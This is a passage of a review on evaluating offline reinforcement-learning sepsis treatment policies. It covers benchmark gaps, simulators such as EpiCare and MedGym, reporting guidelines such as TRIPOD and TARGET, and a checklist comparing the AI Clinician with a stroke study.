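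In one set of tests, the benchmarks used the true transition probabilities for supported treatments, and none of the 152,237 certified comparisons on the sepsis simulator was wrong. The mathematics guarantees 110,330 of these, so only the other 41,907, which relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit, could have been wrong. Among uncertified pairs, the averaging rule was wrong in 60.5% of the cases where it ranked one policy above the other.

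The assumption held in this simulator because the simulated doctors usually chose the best treatment, which meant the treatments they rarely gave were mostly harmful. It also held when the doctors chose less carefully. But in Garnet problems where the team deliberately made rare treatments beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong.

A real benchmark has to estimate its transition probabilities from a limited number of patients. When the team estimated them the same way, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong on the sepsis simulator and 9.2% on the Garnet problems. Most of the errors on the sepsis simulator came from comparing two policies that used only supported treatments, so the rule for filling gaps could not have caused them. In one setting with 2,000 simulated hospital stays, 89 certified comparisons ranked one of five methods above a restricted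 form of implicit Q-learning, and all 89 were wrong.

Certification had little advantage in these tests. When the team ranked the same number of pairs by the gap between the midpoints of their intervals, 8.1% of the comparisons on the sepsis simulator were wrong, slightly fewer than with certification. The intervals therefore solve the problem of unsupported treatments but not that of small samples.

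Allowing for sampling error makes the intervals much wider. Resampling the hospital stays reduced errors across seven settings from 11.0% to 2.4%, but it also reduced the share of certified pairs from 80.2% to 49.6%. Stricter confidence sets contained the true value every time, but they covered at least 94% of the possible range on average and certified no pairs. These tests used between 2,000 and 10,000 stays and eight treatments. ICU-Sepsis has more patients but also more treatments, so strict intervals for it would probably also be too wide to use.

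Grouping patients into states causes another kind of error. In one test, the team hid simulated patients' diabetes status from the benchmark but not from the simulated doctors. The share of certified comparisons that were wrong rose from 7.5% to 43.7%. When the team hid glucose as well, the share was only 9.8%, so the size of the error is hard to predict from how much information is missing. ICU-Sepsis also groups patients who differ in ways their doctors could see, and nobody knows its error rate.

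Alif and colleagues recommend publishing an interval for each policy and the probability that the policy uses an unsupported treatment, and reporting the other errors separately. For ICU-Sepsis, the intervals are easy to calculate because the software already includes both rules. If a paper gives only the averaged score, readers can't tell whether a policy uses well-recorded treatments or gets its score mainly from filled-in values.

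### Simulators with invented diseases

Designers can avoid gaps in the data by inventing the disease, as Hargrave and colleagues did for their 2024 benchmark, EpiCare. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) describes EpiCare's patients as moving between disease states according to a table of probabilities. Each treatment changes these probabilities and has its own chances of causing remission or an adverse event.

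According to *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), there are 16 treatments, and the reward gives a policy 64 points for remission and subtracts 64 for an adverse event and 1 to 4 for treatment costs.

EpiCare's designers define the effect of every treatment, so researchers can measure a treatment's result even if it never appears in the training data. This makes EpiCare better suited than ICU-Sepsis to testing whether an algorithm handles rare treatments well. But each random seed creates a different disease, with its own symptoms and treatment effects, so two papers' results are comparable only if they use the same seeds. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling* averages its results over eight of these diseases. A high score shows that an algorithm can learn from simulated records, but it is not evidence about sepsis.

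DTR-Bench, which Luo's group released in 2024, is another simulated platform for treatment policies. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, point out that DTR-Bench, EpiCare and ICU-Sepsis all use fixed time steps. None of them can therefore show whether a policy would do better if it could also choose when to change treatment.

### Simulators that learn how patients respond

Researchers can also train neural networks on hospital records to simulate patients. In *Sepsis World Model*, an early example, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) trained three networks on MIMIC records to predict a patient's next condition, when the stay would end and whether the patient would survive. They then trained a deep Q-network by having it treat the simulated patients.

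When only survival was rewarded, the policy gave nearly every patient the same treatment, and the simulated stays were far too short. Kiani and colleagues suspect that the simulator had overfitted to a few treatments that happened to precede good outcomes. Rewards for SOFA and lactate made the doses vary more but did not fix the short stays.

The network that predicted when a stay would end was 97% accurate on recorded patients. If stays average 14 steps, a network that never predicted an end would be 93% accurate. High accuracy therefore did not prevent the simulator from producing unrealistic stays under a new policy.

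MedGym is a newer simulator of this kind, built from MIMIC-III. It combines simplified equations for the body with a neural network that corrects them, and it can predict a patient's condition after any length of time. The sepsis version tracks six measurements and lets a policy control oxygen, vasopressors and fluids. Wang, Kawano and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 770 patients and set 70 of them aside for testing.

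MedGym fixes the simulated patients and the scoring method. Researchers choose the learning algorithm, whether treatment changes come at fixed or flexible times, and whether to train one policy for everyone, for each group of similar patients, or for each patient. The table shows one algorithm's results on the 70 test patients, measured by their average SOFA score over the stay (lower is better) and the share of time their lactate was below 4 mmol/L.

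| Policy trained for | SOFA, fixed times | SOFA, flexible times | Safe lactate, fixed times | Safe lactate, flexible times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 7.96 | 7.45 | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| A group of similar patients | 7.23 | 7.16 | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| One patient | 6.41 | 6.20 | 97.5% | 96.0% |

Policies trained for a single patient did best, but doctors could not use them for a new patient, because each was trained on a model fitted to its own patient's whole stay. Wang, Kawano and colleagues present them only as a measure of what perfect knowledge of the patient could achieve. Grouping similar patients has the same problem, since it also relies on models fitted to whole stays.

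Flexible timing lowered SOFA at all three levels, by 0.07 to 0.51 points, but it reduced the time with safe lactate at two of them. The team trained each policy with only one random seed, so chance could explain differences this small.

The sepsis version is also a doubtful guide to vasopressor use. Its six measurements don't include blood pressure, and vasopressors raise lactate in its simplified equations. The reward penalizes the drug twice, once through the SOFA score and once separately. Unless the neural correction adds some benefit, a policy can score well just by giving less of the drug.

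Wang, Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm how their patients would have responded to other treatments. They trained each model on data from one patient, who received one sequence of treatments. If that patient never had a high dose of vasopressor, the model's simulated response to that dose comes from the assumed equations and the network's extrapolation.

ICU-Sepsis has the same gap, but its published list shows which treatments have enough supporting records. MedGym produces a smooth, plausible response to any dose, so responses unsupported by records are harder to spot.

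## What must a paper report for others to reproduce its evaluation?

A paper must report every choice made between the raw database and the final score. Its code must also be public, because some of the faults that Ji's group found in the AI Clinician's processing were visible only in the code. No published guideline appears to cover the whole evaluation of a learned treatment policy, so researchers have to combine parts of several.

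### What existing guidelines cover

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), the field's best-known guidance, is three pages long and gives readers three questions to ask about a study. They are whether the program had all the variables that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients the estimate really rests on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in practice. These questions help a reader decide how far to trust a score, but they do not cover what someone else would need to recompute it.

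TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist from 2024 for reporting models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Under it, a paper should state whether the code for data cleaning, model building and evaluation is available, and should give the full model so that others can apply it to new patients. For a policy like the AI Clinician, the full model would have to include the cluster centres and the scaling of each measurement, because a table of doses is useless without a way to assign patients to states.

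TRIPOD is a guideline for reporting prediction models and was not designed for questions about the effects of treatment. The original 2015 statement, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, excludes studies of causes and studies of how using a model affects patients. There is little reason for such a guideline to require papers to report how often doctors gave the treatment that a policy recommends.

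Papers that follow RECORD, a 2015 reporting guideline for research on routinely collected health data, should report the codes and algorithms used to select patients. RECORD suits the first half of a sepsis evaluation, which includes this selection. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for early tests in which clinicians use an AI system in real care, a stage that few learned policies have reached.

The TARGET statement comes closest to addressing the question behind off-policy evaluation. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues list its 21 items for studies that use existing records to imitate a randomized trial. Researchers first describe the trial they would have liked to run, then explain how they used the records to imitate each part of it. For a sepsis policy, the trial would randomly assign patients to the policy's doses or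 to usual care.

The usual sepsis setup does not meet two TARGET requirements. Follow-up must start when patients enter a treatment group, but most sepsis datasets start 24 hours before onset. The paper must also describe treatments in enough detail for someone to carry them out, and a top dose level with no upper limit is not specific enough.

The 21-item TARGET checklist covers trials that assign each patient to a treatment once and adjust for differences between patients at the start. A sepsis policy may choose a dose 18 times, and each choice has its own confounders. None of the checklist's items requires an effective sample size or a calibration check on the model of the doctors' decisions.

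### Is anyone writing a guideline for learned policies?

The EQUATOR Network keeps a register of reporting guidelines for health research. Its *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* has a section on AI and machine learning, but in 2026 it listed nothing for reinforcement learning or treatment policies. Such a project could still exist elsewhere in the register or outside it. The nearest entry is PRECOG, added in 2022, which is for models that predict what would happen to a patient under different treatments.

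Another project, TRIPOD-Code, will produce a reporting checklist for the code behind prediction models. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, plan to invite at least 200 people to help choose the items. These will cover the code's licence, the software it depends on and whether it is tested. They expect many or most of the recommendations to suit any field that relies on scientific code.

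*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) suggests that each study publish an "evidence card" with seven parts. The card includes results from at least two kinds of estimator, the effective sample size, the share of decisions without reliable support in the data, and the policies that the researchers rejected. It also states whether an action in the data is an order or a treatment that the patient received.

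*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* proposes six checks, some with numerical thresholds. It describes them as a practical version of seven pitfalls from the 2019 guidelines, although those guidelines contain three questions and no list of seven.

Each proposal is the work of one researcher. TARGET, by contrast, drew on a systematic review, a survey of 18 experts and a three-day meeting, and 108 people tried out drafts of its checklist.

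### A minimum report

The table combines items from these guidelines and proposals with problems found in published evaluations. For each item, the last column gives a failure that reporting it would have exposed or made easier to find.

| Item | What to report | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Database and query | Exact database version; the query code and its version | The AI Clinician's code returned 3,007 more stays than the paper reported |
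| Patient flow | Patients, stays and deaths remaining after each exclusion | A rebuilt sepsis cohort was close to the original in size but had nearly twice the death rate |
| Onset and window | The event that sets hour zero; the hours kept; how the code treats patients still in the ICU at the end | Artificial endings made simulated patients go home early |
| Variables and gaps | Every variable with its unit; how gaps were filled, and what share | The AI Clinician's code omitted a measure of chronic illness that the paper listed |
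| Doses | Limits of each level in physical units; which fluids and drugs count | The same 600 mL of fluid was level 2, 3 or 4 in different papers |
| Time step | Its length; whether the state ends before the treatment begins | The state revealed the dose that the policy was about to choose |
| Outcome and reward | Which deaths count and until when; the full formula; the discount per step and per hour | The same care scored 30 or 51, depending on the discount factor |
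| Data split | Whether it is by patient; which patients were used to choose the policy | A policy's final score came from the patients used to select it |
| Behaviour policy | The model of the doctors and its calibration, including for the sickest patients | Errors were largest where dosing matters most |
| Estimators | At least two kinds, with intervals and effective sample sizes; the doctors' average recorded return | Two estimators ranked a sedation policy and the doctors in opposite orders |
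| Simple baselines | Random doses, no treatment, imitation of doctors and a plausible clinical rule | Random doses scored 25 points above the doctors |
| Search | All seeds, settings and models tried, and how the final one was chosen | Different seeds gave similar scores but very different vasopressor doses |
| Unsupported actions | How the paper defines them; how often the policy uses them; how the evaluation treats them | A policy recommended a high dose on the evidence of six patients |

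A paper can report some of these items and still leave out details readers need. For example, *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) excludes MIMIC-III stays with "severe missingness or invalid treatment records". To apply that rule, another group needs a numerical limit for missingness and a definition of "invalid". The study's 5,000 training patients supply about 85,000 transitions, or about 17 each, while trajectories in the AI Clinician's data averaged about 14 steps. The exclusions may have removed many short stays. Reporting the number of stays and their average length after each exclusion would show whether this happened.

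For the behaviour policy, researchers can sort the predicted probabilities into bands and report how often doctors actually gave the dose in each band. They should also report the average importance weight before normalization. If the model of the doctors is right, and doctors sometimes give every treatment that the new policy might give, the expected weight is

E[w] = Σ P(trajectory under μ) × [P(trajectory under π) / P(trajectory under μ)] = Σ P(trajectory under π) = 1

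where the sum runs over all trajectories possible under μ. An average of 0.02 or 40 is therefore a warning. Either the model is wrong, or the result depends on rare patients with enormous weights, whom a sample can easily miss or over-represent. A WIS result does not reveal the problem, because its weights are normalized.

The effective sample size also doesn't show what kind of patients remain after weighting. Cashin and colleagues suggest reporting patients' characteristics before and after adjustment. For a sepsis policy, a table of SOFA, lactate and age at the start of treatment, with and without the weights, would show whether the policy was scored on much healthier patients than the doctors were. Such a table would have helped settle the dispute over the AI Clinician's zero-drug policy.

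A paper should report how many models the researchers tried and which analyses they planned in advance. Alif and colleagues wrote three hypotheses into their code before the first run and labelled all their other analyses exploratory, so readers can tell which findings the group set out to test. Treatment-policy researchers could do the same by choosing the main reward, estimator and comparison before they look at the test patients' data.

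### How to share a study when the patient data are restricted

Researchers who use MIMIC cannot attach patient records to a paper, but they can let other approved users check almost every step. They can start by sharing the code that turns the original tables into the final dataset. This code should run from beginning to end without manual edits and print the number of stays and deaths after each exclusion.

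Stay identifiers let approved users check whether they have selected the same patients. The original AI Clinician cohort had 17,083 stays and Ji's rerun had 20,090. From these counts, at most 85% of the stays found in either cohort are in both, and the overlap could be much lower. A file that also gives each stay's onset time and whether it was in the training or test set would be even more useful. Like other derived patient data, this file belongs on PhysioNet.

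File checksums help another group find the step at which its data began to differ from the original. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character in the file changes. Researchers can publish one each for the original tables, the selected stays, the finished trajectories and the importance weights. If another group matches the checksum for the selected stays but not the one for the trajectories, the difference arose while building the trajectories, for example in filling gaps or adding up doses. Both groups must first sort the rows and round the numbers in the same way, or harmless differences in order and rounding will change the checksums.

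A synthetic test set lets people without database access run the code. Pollard and colleagues note that demonstration or synthetic data can help others understand, test and reuse code when the real data must stay private. Records that merely resemble real ones show that the program runs, but a few invented patients with known correct results can show whether it does the right thing. Useful cases would include:

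- a patient who is still in intensive care when the data window closes;
- a patient with a 20-hour gap between measurements;
- a patient whose vasopressor stops five minutes into a time step;
- a patient with two ICU stays, which must both go into the training set or both into the test set.

The first case could have exposed the AI Clinician's artificial endings if whoever wrote the expected result had decided not to count this patient as discharged. Patient records invented by hand contain no real person's data, so researchers can post them anywhere.

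The last requirement is a fixed software environment. A container packages the code with the exact versions of the programs it needs, so that a later update does not change the result. The package should also include the random seeds. Some calculations on graphics processors vary slightly even with the same seed, so researchers should state how close a rerun must come to the original result to count as a match.

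### Two papers checked against the list

The AI Clinician paper shows what an influential study reported in 2018. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, from August 2026, describes its evaluation in unusual detail. It used a registry of stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals rather than an intensive-care database, but its evaluation has the same parts. Its policy chooses among combinations of drugs that prevent clots and lower cholesterol.

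| Item | AI Clinician | Stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| Code | On request at first; public since January 2019 | Release planned |
| Patients | Exclusions listed, but the released code selects a different number | Explains why its three main cohorts differ in size |
| Time window | Stated, but different in the code | Two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge |
| Variables and gaps | Lists 48; the code has 47 | 421; the early reward is zero when the 24-hour score is missing, as it is for about 80% of patients |
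| Outcome and reward | Complete | Formulas for the main rewards; 14 versions tried |
| Data split | By admission, so one person could be in both sets | By patient, in five parts, with three seeds |
| Estimators | WIS with intervals; no effective sample size | FQE with intervals and a doubly robust check; effective sample size of 0.21% |
| Simple baselines | Random doses and no drugs | Imitation of doctors; no fixed rule among its five algorithm families |
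| Search | 500 models; selection rule stated | About 450 training runs |
| Rare treatments | Removed below five cases | Gives the frequency of each treatment; guideline rules block some choices |

The AI Clinician paper does better on reporting than its reputation might suggest. It reports the number of models and includes two simple baselines, which many later papers left out. Its main weakness on this list is that its text doesn't match its code, which readers could discover only after the code became public.

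The stroke study describes its evaluation more fully, but outsiders can't yet check the description against the code. The paper defines its six treatments from prescriptions at discharge, but the first of the two decisions comes in the acute phase, so anyone rebuilding the study needs the code to confirm which records supply that first treatment. The paper also reports a good calibration slope of 1.03, but this is for the model that predicts patients' outcomes, not the one that predicts doctors' choices.

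The study's estimates changed with the reward, so a paper needs to report which reward it used. The main outcome was disability three months after the stroke. With a standard reward, FQE estimated that the policy did slightly better than the doctors, by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for early deterioration, the difference grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The study then used a model to predict results from each patient's condition at admission. After it subtracted these predictions, the difference was 0.0025, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.291).

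If the paper had reported only the second reward, readers would have seen strong evidence for the policy. The result would have stayed significant even after a strict correction for trying 14 rewards, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0036. The subtraction is also imperfect, since by the study's estimate it could remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect. But because the paper reports all the results, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the reward.

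### Would a checklist help?

The most practical objection is that cleaning up research code takes time that a small group may not have, and a long checklist may discourage it from publishing at all. Much of the information already exists, however, because a program can't run without a time step, a discount factor and dose limits. Extra runs can also take fairly little computing time. The stroke study used about 350 hours on one graphics processor for roughly 450 runs, or less than an hour each. A group that can do only part of the list should start with the query code, the counts and the stay identifiers, since other approved users can work out many of the remaining details from them.

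A standard could also entrench a poor design. Luo and colleagues call for uniform standards and methods, but sepsis researchers already share many methods, and one of these, the 4-hour time step, became common without good evidence that it was the best choice. Cashin and colleagues avoid this problem in TARGET, which guides what researchers report but doesn't restrict their choice of methods. A sepsis checklist could likewise include the time step as an item to report without prescribing one.

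Numerical thresholds are riskier. The stroke study's checklist requires an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients. By that rule, an effective sample size of 27 from 270 patients would pass and one of 400 from 40,000 would fail, although the second estimate would usually be far more precise. The rule would also favour policies that stay close to what doctors already do. Reporting the effective sample size and the width of the interval is more useful.

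A completed checklist does not always make a paper much easier to judge. The vasopressin study OVISS included a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist. Murray and colleagues praise it for this, but they still had to ask how the study had selected its patients. This may be partly because the checklist is for prediction models, while OVISS evaluated a treatment rule.

Passing even a specific test can be misleading. The E-value for sensitivity to unrecorded factors was 1.46 in OVISS and 18.37 for the stroke study's result with the deterioration penalty. But the stroke study's formula divides the policy's lead by its standard error, so the E-value rises as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the benefit stays the same. The lead was only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients, and it largely disappeared when the study adjusted the reward. The study acknowledges that its calculation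 is non-standard and that E-values do not test for confounding in the reward.

Advice alone has not made good reporting routine. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* applied its six checks to the AI Clinician and two papers from 2024 and 2025. None of the three reported an effective sample size, although the two later papers appeared years after the 2019 guidelines explained why it matters. Three well-known papers are not a representative sample, and one of them used matching instead of importance weights. Pollard and colleagues are reviewing how well a wider set of papers that used TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI follow the advice on sharing code.

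None of this evidence compares similar papers written with and without a checklist, so it cannot show how much a checklist improves reporting. A journal could test this by randomly assigning submissions to standard review or to a review in which the reviewer also runs the code on invented patient data and checks the results against the expected ones.
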